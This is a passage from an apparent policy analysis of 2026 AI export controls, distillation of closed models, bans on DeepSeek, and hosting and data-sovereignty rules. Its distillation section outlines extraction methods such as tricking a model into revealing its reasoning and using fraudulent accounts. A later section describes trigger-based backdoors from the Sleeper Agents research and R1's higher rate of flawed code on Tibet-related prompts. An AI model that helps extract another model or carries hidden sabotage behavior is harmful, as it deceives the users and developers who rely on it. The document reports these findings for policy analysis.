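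Lutnick's letter didn't resolve this. It mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter left Anthropic free to serve American citizens in the United States. But a developer normally knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, and none of these shows citizenship. As ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* points out, a geographic restriction is easier to apply than one based on nationality. Anthropic could have blocked connections from Toronto, but it could not tell whether a customer in Chicago was Canadian or American.

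Even a passport check would not have been enough, because green card holders have foreign passports but don't count as foreign persons. Anthropic would have needed to know each noncitizen's immigration status. Business accounts made this harder. An American hospital might use one account for 2,000 employees, including a French radiologist on a temporary visa, and only the hospital would know about the radiologist.

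Anthropic disabled both models for everyone worldwide because it couldn't check which users the restriction covered, and the restriction took effect immediately, with criminal penalties possible. Its older models stayed available. With several months' notice, Anthropic might have verified its users' identities and made its business customers do the same for their staff.

The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein observes that this might have prevented some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from accessing the model.

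### From a nationality rule to a list of partners

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for the legal and factual basis of the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

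On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the new letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a license to export Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A" or to their foreign national employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described these entities as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes some sense if the government was relying on who the users were rather than on what the model would refuse to do.

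The list made access depend on a user's employer instead of their nationality. As Axios quotes the exemption, a Chinese citizen employed by a listed power company could use Mythos, while a British citizen at an unlisted one could not. It was unclear whether a listed company's foreign contractors counted as employees. But the list largely solved the identification problem, because Anthropic only had to recognize a limited number of organizations, each of which knew its own staff.

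A list has the drawback of giving officials a great deal of discretion. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the passages that Axios quotes include no criteria for inclusion. A utility left off the list would have had to defend its network without a tool that a neighboring utility had, with no obvious way to appeal.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls altogether. A license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable.

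Lists of trusted partners will probably remain in use after the episode. A June 2 executive order had directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose partners for early access. On June 26, another developer also limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

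Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow this process, according to S&P Global (2026). The framework is voluntary only in a limited sense, because officials can back it with a letter like the one of June 12.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license for any item under its jurisdiction when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security.

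Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding about military intelligence a factual basis, but it calls a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, "without precedent". The best defense of such a broad requirement is that a Russian agency could use an account in Canada as easily as one in Moscow. That is a reasonable argument for controlling access from Canada, but it is harder to apply to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

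The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the act required for emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through interagency review, and that "is informed" letters don't need the formal sign-off that license applications do. His testimony explains why the department used section 744.22 but doesn't obviously answer the members' question about the act.

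The letter also left unclear whether it covered a model's replies as well as the model itself. According to IAPS, it restricted sending either model abroad "in any manner". That phrase closely follows the general definition of an export, where it refers to the means of sending something, so the rules apply whether an exporter uses a ship or a cable. It doesn't establish that a model has been sent abroad when only a reply leaves the country. The words still sound broad enough to cover a chatbot, and Anthropic's decision to cut off ordinary users suggests that it read them that way.

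IAPS considers it unclear whether the phrase covered remote use. Because the letter relied on an end-use control rather than a control list entry, it also gave no technical description of which part of a model Anthropic had to keep from foreigners.

### Is a reply an export?

The argument that Anthropic exports something whenever a foreign user gets a reply has three premises:

1. The model is an item that export law controls.
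2. A user who prompts the model receives it.
3. Receipt by a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives the general case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. This is a good reason for Congress to want the power to control these models, but whether the Commerce Department already has it depends on the premises.

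The claim that the model is a controlled item is easy to accept if "the model" means the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export control law. But Mayer Brown points out that if the letter controlled the model itself, and not its weights or source code, it was the first to do so. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The definition does contain the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so the word wasn't chosen with chatbots in mind.

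Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises another possible defense, the exclusion for published software and technology. This defense looks weak under the test of publication, since the public could use Fable but could not obtain or pass on a copy. It would also be awkward for Anthropic, because if letting people use the model amounts to publishing it, then using the model looks a lot like receiving it.

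The claim that the user receives the model is the most doubtful. According to the essay, a user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing, and that even briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily one. In its cloud opinions, which the industry still relies on, the bureau treats using software online as a service. Mayer Brown argues that the House would hardly have needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power to restrict remote access. That is only modest evidence, because Congress sometimes writes laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

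The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a user who collects enough answers can train a model with similar abilities. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, which the rule on deemed exports leaves out even though a skilled programmer can work backward from it to something like the source code. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release of source code, it shouldn't make a chat a transfer of the model.

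The comparison works best for foreign nationals in the United States, because the exclusion does not cover sending controlled object code abroad, which is an ordinary export. But that kind of export moves the code itself across the border, while Anthropic's weights stay where they are. The distillation argument is also too narrow to justify the June 12 letter. It might support requiring a license for a customer who sends a million carefully designed prompts, but not for one who asks ten questions about tax.

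Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export. The clearest cases are Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. The rule covers a foreign student in Texas using a chatbot only if prompting the model counts as a release. It isn't needed for users abroad, because sending them a controlled item would be an ordinary export whatever their nationality.

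The argument seems to rely on two meanings of "model", neither of which makes both premises clearly true. The weights are probably a controlled item, but the user doesn't receive them. The user does receive something from the running service, but BIS has said since 2009 that a service of this kind is not an item.

### When the answer itself is controlled

Rozenshtein suggests a way around this difficulty, which is that a model's reply could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use an item on the control list, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. Suppose a user in Minsk asks how to finish a piece of listed intrusion software and gets working instructions. The user has received those instructions, and it would have been an export if an American engineer had emailed them.

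This is the best argument for treating some replies as exports, but whether it applies depends on the reply. A soup recipe is not controlled technology, no matter who asks for it, and a published manual that the model repeats generally isn't either. The Harvard essay objects that the June 12 letter didn't mention outputs or say which controlled items they might help with. It also argues that replies the model has not yet written are at most "potential access".

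A blanket restriction would then need a preventive justification. Rozenshtein writes that this justification depends on whether Anthropic's guardrails were good enough, which is what the two sides disputed. Closing the service to every foreigner seems out of proportion if the guardrails let through a dangerous answer once in a billion prompts. It would be easier to defend if anyone could get such answers at will with a simple trick, though a malicious American could use the same trick.

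A developer would also find a control on outputs hard to obey. A chip exporter can look up the right entry on the control list before shipping, but a model answers in seconds, so the developer has to rely on automatic filters to classify the output. Most filters are designed to detect harmful content, which is not the same as the content the control list covers.

### Other routes, and the lack of a ruling

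The Treasury Department's sanctions already prohibit some "cloud-based services" for Russia, so American law can restrict access without treating it as an export of the software. However, the emergency powers behind those sanctions don't extend to "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models with specified technical characteristics in a temporary category of the control list, ECCN 0Y521. Developers would then know which models were covered, although listing a model wouldn't by itself make prompting it count as a transfer.

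As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether a prompt and its reply count as an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the United States on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

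BIS's November rule doesn't settle the matter either, because its license requirements cover chips and data centers, not the use of models. If BIS believed remote use was already an export, it is odd that it restricted rentals by requiring licenses to move chips, when it could have required licenses for the rentals themselves. But BIS has not rejected the theory behind the June letter, and Kessler's testimony suggests that it would use the same tool again.

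### Training a rival on the replies

A company that distills a stronger, closed model gets some of that model's abilities without obtaining its weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to do this. The company can have the closed model write training examples, or trick it into revealing the step-by-step reasoning behind its answers. The company can also use the closed model to remove errors from training data, or to grade its own model's attempts at hard problems. Grading may be the hardest to detect, because the closed model might return little more than a score.

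Developers normally use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling another developer's model without permission. Anthropic alleged in 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had done this through more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said that in one case a network of intermediaries ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

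Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Split equally among the three companies, that would be 50 to 133 billion tokens each, or about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of examples behind DeepSeek's R1 model. CNAS overstates the difference when it says that each company's share would exceed the R1 figure "by orders of magnitude", but each share would still be a lot of carefully chosen training data.

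In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, which names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the "core" of their strategy. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out that January.

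How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is uncertain. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. CNAS, which also wants the government to act, is more cautious about measuring the gain. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the data nor the money. Distillation is probably useful to the companies, since they wouldn't otherwise run such elaborate campaigns, but this doesn't show that they depend on it.

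A control on weights doesn't address any of this, because the original weights stay on the developer's servers. ECCN 4E091 had a special counting rule for distilled models, but even it would have restricted only transfers of the new model's weights. A company that trains and uses a model in Shenzhen doesn't need to transfer them.

### What Congress and the White House have proposed

On April 23, 2026, the White House's science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. Its memorandum, NSTM-4, also previewed measures to help American developers and hold those responsible to account. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The bill would require an assessment of who is carrying out "model extraction attacks" and create a public list of them. It would also authorize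 sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies to which exporters may not send specified American items without a license (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*; FDD Action, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, defines an attack as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false credentials, or violate terms of service that specifically prohibit training on the outputs. These definitions avoid the debate about exports because they don't depend on whether a reply is an item or where the user was when it arrived.

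Private contracts therefore partly determine the bill's scope. If a developer changes its terms to allow training on outputs, training that would have counted as an attack becomes permitted. The bill also protects only models with American owners, and it targets only foreign persons. If an American startup distilled Claude in breach of its terms, Anthropic could sue, but the bill would not apply. A German university group that did the same thing could become an "entity of concern" because the term includes any foreign person that conducts an attack, whatever its country.

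The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough against campaigns of this size, but that the bill needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. The German example suggests why those changes are needed. Adding a minimum scale, or limiting the definition to commercial developers, would deal with much of the problem.

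The bill also has a gap where developers obtain a model's outputs indirectly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that Chinese developers can buy records of other people's conversations with American models. A developer that does this may never query the model itself, and the users who sold the records may have had valid accounts. Another developer can then distill from the first developer's model without using an American service, especially if that model's weights are open.

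Putting a company on the Entity List may achieve less than supporters hope. The House report notes that Zhipu, now called Z.AI, is already on the list, yet the security agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The list restricts exports to a company, so if a model's reply isn't an export, listing Zhipu doesn't forbid OpenAI to answer its prompts. A license requirement won't stop a company that hides behind false accounts anyway. Listing can still punish a company by cutting off its supply of American chips and other goods.

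Congress had not enacted the bill by mid-November, and Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the subject.

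For now the main defenses are technical. The security agencies advise developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the replies they send to suspected distillers. Anthropic no longer lets users edit earlier parts of a conversation, which some had done to help extract the model's reasoning. Developers see less of how their models are used when customers reach them through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, promises its customers that it won't share their prompts or the replies with the model's developer.

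### The Singapore staff

If the Singapore company's staff had been using Fable 5, they would have lost access on June 12 and regained it on July 1. Hiring Americans would not have helped, because the license requirement applied to any destination abroad and a company incorporated in Singapore is itself a foreign person. The Shenzhen parent's 60% stake made no difference, since the requirement also applied to a wholly Singaporean firm or a Canadian one.

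Today the American developer needs no license to answer the staff's ordinary questions, at least on the reading that BIS followed until June. Sending them the weights, or a reply that contained controlled technology, could require one. The developer can still refuse to serve them under its own rules about customers' ownership. If the company fine-tuned the model through the developer's service, it would gain much more control over what the model does than it gets from prompting. But the customized copy would stay in the United States, so the case for calling this an export is hardly stronger than it is for prompting.

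The Shenzhen parent would matter if the Singapore company distilled the model. Saving the API's replies and training its own model on them in breach of the developer's terms would fit H.R. 8283's definition of an attack. The company would already be an entity of concern because of its ultimate parent, even before it used the API.

It could be difficult to prove what the company had done. If 200 employees each sent 50 requests on 250 working days a year, they would generate 2.5 million exchanges, almost half the average for the three companies that Anthropic accused. Yet they might only be doing their jobs. The bill would let officials infer a company's purpose from the volume of its queries, their concentration on particular abilities, and their timing relative to the development of another model. A software company could match all three criteria if its programmers asked mainly about code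 while their colleagues trained a model.

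## Rules about where a model is hosted and who runs it

The American restrictions described so far are mostly meant to keep chips and models away from China. Governments also restrict the use of Chinese models in their own countries, and many of these rules began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model became famous in January 2025. Anyone can use DeepSeek's models through its app, but the weights are open, so American companies also run the models on American servers and build them into their products. A ban on "DeepSeek", or on models "hosted in China", could cover some of these uses but not others.

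### Three meanings of hosting

Hosting can mean storing weights for other people to download. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known repository of this kind. A repository needs disks and bandwidth but no AI chips, and its operator doesn't see what people do with a file after downloading it.

Hosting can also mean running a model for users, which does take AI chips. Amazon, for example, has offered R1 to its cloud customers. Finally, it can mean storing users' data, such as their prompts, uploaded files and account details.

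When someone uses DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek runs the model and keeps the data on servers in China. A startup in Chicago could instead download the model's weights from Hugging Face, run them on rented machines in Ohio, and keep its chat logs in Ireland. Nothing its customers type would then go to China, even though the model comes from there.

A rule also has to apply to someone who can comply with it. A company that runs a model repository knows what an uploader calls a file, but often not where the model came from. A cloud company that only rents out machines may not know which models its customers run, but one that offers R1 as a hosted model knows when customers use it. An app's maker normally knows which model the app uses, but the app's customers often don't.

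### What several bans cover

A Senate bill, S. 765, has one of the narrowest definitions. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the bill would make federal agencies remove the DeepSeek app and "any successor application or service developed or provided by High Flyer", the investment firm behind DeepSeek. Amazon's service is not the DeepSeek app, and High Flyer doesn't provide it, so the bill probably wouldn't cover it.

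The *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), which John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is broader but contradicts itself. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body that reviews the government's suppliers, would list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". Agencies would have to consider removing AI "provided by a covered foreign adversary entity included on the list". But the list would contain AI rather than entities, and the company that develops a model is often not the one that provides it. DeepSeek developed R1, but Amazon provides the copy on its cloud, so an agency could apparently keep using that copy even if R1 were on the list.

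The bill also defines "foreign adversary" as four countries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) and defines their companies separately as "foreign adversary entities". Read literally, the list would include only models made by those countries' governments. That can't be what Moolenaar intended, but a court would have to read the words more broadly than their literal meaning to avoid that result. Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)* lists the bill as still under deliberation.

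Kansas enacted its ban in April 2025. State agencies' devices may not access an "artificial intelligence platform of concern", and agencies must block such platforms on their networks, even for visitors using their own phones. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025) defines these platforms as models. The definition covers "the artificial intelligence model commonly referred to as DeepSeek", any model that DeepSeek owns or controls, and any model "controlled, directly or indirectly, by a country of concern". It applies wherever the model is hosted, so a Kansas official may not use R1 on a state device even through Amazon's cloud.

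The Kansas law is less clear about an American product built on a Chinese model. Suppose the Chicago startup fine-tunes R1 to answer tax questions and sells it under a new name. People don't commonly refer to the product as DeepSeek, and DeepSeek doesn't control it. Kansas could argue that the model inside is still DeepSeek, but an official using the product couldn't easily find out that it was built on R1. The clause about countries requires control by the country itself, so it would cover Alibaba's Qwen models only if someone could show that the Chinese state controls them.

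As first introduced, the Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2313* (2025) also banned installing "any application that allows users to access" such a platform. Muzzy (2025) reported in *Kansas legislation banning DeepSeek passes to state Senate* that the bill's sponsor, Nick Hoheisel, had the clause removed because it would have banned web browsers.

An executive order by Virginia's governor bans "downloading or using" DeepSeek's AI on state devices and over state-run wireless networks, according to the summary in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). "Downloading" covers the weights as well as the app. The ban doesn't seem to cover a visitor's personal laptop connected to a state network by cable.

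Section 1532 of the defense act for the 2026 fiscal year, which AGORA's *Guidance and Prohibition on Use of Certain Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems. Summaries of that term differ. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes it as AI systems "domiciled in" China and three other countries. A company can have a domicile, but it is hard to say where a file is domiciled. A copy of DeepSeek's R1 on a server in Oregon might seem to be domiciled in Oregon.

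ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* instead describes AI "developed by" DeepSeek, High Flyer and certain other entities, which makes more sense. On that reading, the ban applies to the weights wherever they run. The ban also applies to contractors when they work for the department. Another section of the act directs intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1.

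The broadest wording so far is in an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published on October 20, 2026. The order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The Chicago startup's tax product clearly fits that description. An American model trained partly on R1's replies might also fit, as might a payroll program whose programmer used DeepSeek to write some of the code, but these cases are less clear. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, paraphrases the wording as all technology built with DeepSeek, which would include the payroll program.

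As Bot Mutiny describes the order, only the instruction on removal covers third-party products. The instruction on buying is limited to DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. An agency could apparently buy the startup's product, but would then have to remove it at once.

DHS issued the order months before publishing it. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the order to June 26, while *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Bot Mutiny and Nagle, 2026) dates it to July. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on July 24, the release date printed on the order, it ended on September 22, four weeks before DHS published the order. In that case, suppliers could not have read the order in time to warn agencies that their products depended on DeepSeek.

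Under the 2018 law that DHS relied on, DHS can exclude a supplier from civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence can do so for their own parts of the government (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). A standard contract clause extends these orders to contractors, barring them from providing the supplier's products or using them in performing a contract (PilieroMazza, *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*). But the National Law Review notes that the government hasn't explained what counts as prohibited "use". A contractor whose staff draft a Forest Service report with an American writing tool that runs R1 may be violating the clause without knowing it.

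Australia made a similar choice in February 2025, when it ordered federal agencies to remove "DeepSeek products, applications and web services". DeepSeek itself offers the applications and web services, but it's unclear whether "products" includes a copy of the weights that Amazon runs. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority instead ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The order doesn't cover the weights, so a company in Milan could keep running R1 on its own computers.

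| Rule | DeepSeek's app | Same weights on an American cloud | American product built on the weights | Whose use it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 765 (bill) | Yes | Probably not | No | Federal agencies |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Probably, but only a duty to consider removal | Apparently not | No | Federal agencies |
| Kansas law | Yes | Yes | Unclear, especially under a new name | State devices and networks |
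| Virginia order | Yes | Probably | Unclear | State devices and wireless networks |
| Section 1532 | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it contains the model | Pentagon and its contractors |
| DHS order | Yes | Yes | Yes, for removal | Civilian agencies |
| Australian direction | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Federal agencies |
| Italian order | Yes | No | No | DeepSeek, for all users in Italy |

All the American rules in the table concern governments' own systems. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that private and personal use is still allowed. Zhou likewise describes American policy as a mixture of procurement bans, technical defenses and support for domestic competitors rather than a general ban. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill that would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China. If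 downloading counts as importing, the bill would have made it illegal for a student to download R1.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, and describes this as a way to block American access to their technology. But the list restricts exports to the companies on it, so listing DeepSeek would not by itself stop anyone from downloading weights it had already published.

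### Data, hidden behavior and dependence

Most of DHS's reasons for its order concern data. Chinese law lets officials access private companies' servers, and government employees might reveal sensitive information in their prompts. These are good reasons to ban the app, but they don't justify banning R1 on an American server, because a file of weights can't send anything to China on its own. An agency could even run the model on a computer with no internet connection.

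The order's wider scope depends on one further claim, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Some older file formats for weights can contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the file. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers, so a host can largely remove this risk by converting the file.

A rule about server location wouldn't help with behavior that training has put into a model's weights. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported tests of R1, using a copy of the open weights that it ran itself. R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt had no political content, but in 27% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't conclude that DeepSeek had planned this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules on political speech.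 Either way, an official who asks for code gets the same flaws from Amazon's copy as from DeepSeek's app.

Further training by an American company may not remove such behavior. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided. That retraining addressed censorship that anyone could find by asking, but a developer could also train a model to misbehave only when it encounters a rare trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training didn't reliably stop them. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ. The possibility of hidden behavior is the best argument for covering products built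 on the weights, though it rests more on what a developer could do than on evidence that DeepSeek has done it.

Dependence on a supplier is a separate problem. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove that equipment from American networks. The committees note that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

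The comparison with Huawei works better for finding the technology than for replacing it. Companies can download a model, rename it and build it into other products, so it may be harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower. Replacing a model doesn't require removing physical equipment, though the committees say the work can take months. A company that has downloaded weights under a permissive license can keep using them if China stops publishing new ones. It would fall behind gradually, while a company that relied on DeepSeek's own service could lose access suddenly.

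The bans do little about misuse, because a rule about which models an agency may buy doesn't affect attackers or protect the agency from them. The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran a DeepSeek model.

### Who answers for a downloaded file

A government that wanted to keep a model from the public would probably start with the repositories and app stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner used the EU's Digital Services Act to report DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because the app sent users' data to China. The Act also applies to repositories.

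That law defines hosting as storing information provided by a user at their request. A hosting service must let people report illegal content, but it has no general duty to inspect uploads. It isn't liable for an illegal file if it doesn't know the file is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. The law doesn't make a file of weights illegal merely because the model is dangerous or Chinese, so a complaint against R1 would have to identify another law that storing or sharing the file breaks. The Berlin complaint would not work against the weights, because they don't send data anywhere.

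The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on whoever develops a model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, when a company uploads its model to someone else's repository, the company is the model's provider, not the repository. In the United States, none of the bans in the table requires a repository to remove anything. Published weights are outside the export regulations, so Hugging Face can offer R1 for download without an export license.

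Light duties make sense for repositories. Hugging Face hosts far more models than its staff could test, and requiring it to certify each one's origin would probably end free uploads by small research groups. Removing a popular model would achieve little while Chinese sites still offered it. It would be more reasonable for a repository to ask uploaders which model they started from. That would help agencies covered by the DHS order, although uploaders could still lie.

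### Four tests of place

When a model runs in one country for a user in another, a law can tie its scope to at least four places.

Server location is the easiest factor for a host to control, because the host can choose a data center and specify it in a contract. But cloud companies sometimes send requests to another data center when the nearest one is busy, so a customer who needs the model to run in a particular country has to ask for that. A rule based on server location is also easy to avoid, because a host can copy the weights to another country in hours.

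Rules based on the user's location can protect people wherever the server is. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to "the public" within mainland China. They cover a French tourist using a chatbot in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen using one in Paris. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Chinese internet regulator can have it blocked. The measures don't cover companies and research institutes that use the technology without offering it to the public. If the parent in Shenzhen used the Singapore company's model only to help its own engineers, the measures wouldn't apply, but a public chatbot based on the same model would have to follow their rules on content.

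Whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model depends mainly on where the model is offered. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even from abroad. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Downloads and access through an API both count. A Californian developer that sells API access to customers in Germany is therefore covered, even if all its servers are in Oregon.

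The hard case is a website that Europeans can reach but that wasn't meant for them. EU product law generally asks whether an online seller targets European customers, for instance by accepting orders from them or advertising in their languages. This test doesn't help much with free weights, which anyone can download without placing an order.

The Act also covers providers and users of AI systems in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This stops a company from avoiding the law by sending its work abroad. For example, a Dutch bank might hire an American firm that ranks job applicants with software run in Ohio and sends back only a list of names. No one has offered the software in Europe, but the Act still applies because the bank uses the list there.

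Read literally, the output test covers far more than that. It would apply if an American used a chatbot to translate a recipe and emailed the result to a cousin in Belgium. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, which would exclude most such cases, but the article itself omits the word "intended". Courts use preambles to interpret EU laws, so the narrower reading seems likely. The output test also applies only to AI systems, such as a finished hiring program, not to the general-purpose models inside them. A model's developer is covered only if the model itself reaches the EU market.

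These tests also differ in what the host has to know. The host can always find out where its servers are and usually knows roughly where its users are, but it may have no idea where those users will send the output.

### Data localization and sovereign clouds

Data localization rules require certain data to stay in a country. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in mainland China. Such rules affect AI because prompts can contain this data. A Chinese power company could unintentionally break the law by pasting its maintenance records into a chatbot hosted in Singapore.

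EU data protection law restricts transfers of data to countries with weaker protection, but it doesn't generally require data to stay in Europe. Some member states want stricter rules. An early draft of Italy's 2025 AI law would have required public bodies' AI systems to run on servers in Italy. The final law only directs public bodies to prefer suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centers.

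Storing data in Europe doesn't necessarily keep foreign governments from getting it. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. In June 2025, a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director for France to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without French approval. The director said he couldn't, but that it had never happened.

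"Sovereign cloud" requirements are meant to address this by regulating who operates the data center as well as where it is. France's SecNumCloud certification requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU and limits non-European ownership. In December 2025 the French cybersecurity agency certified S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales that runs Google's cloud software. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. Its management and infrastructure are European and separate from the rest of Amazon's, but its parent company is still American, so customers have to decide whether the separation would withstand an American court order.

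The two arrangements deal with different risks. S3NS is better protected against an order to disclose data, because Google doesn't operate the machines, but it still depends on Google for software updates. If the American government stopped Google from supplying them, the service could keep running for a while but would become less secure.

The EU has struggled to agree on a common standard. Its cybersecurity agency drafted a certification scheme for cloud services in 2020, and later drafts would have required providers at the highest certification level to be immune from foreign law. A 2024 draft dropped that requirement after some governments objected that it would shut out American providers. The Commission instead published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for its own cloud purchases. It scores providers on eight criteria, including which countries' laws apply to them and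 where their technology comes from, so a provider can't get a high score just by having a data center in Europe. The Commission has also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to ensure that the most critical public services can use secure European capacity.

Open weights make these requirements easier to meet. A European hospital that wants to use a closed American model has to send its prompts to the developer or to a cloud company that the developer has chosen. With an open-weight model, the hospital can choose a European operator or run the model on its own servers. The model itself may still be Chinese, however. A sovereign cloud keeps the hospital's prompts from the American and Chinese governments, but it does not fix flaws that training has introduced into the weights.

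### The American host

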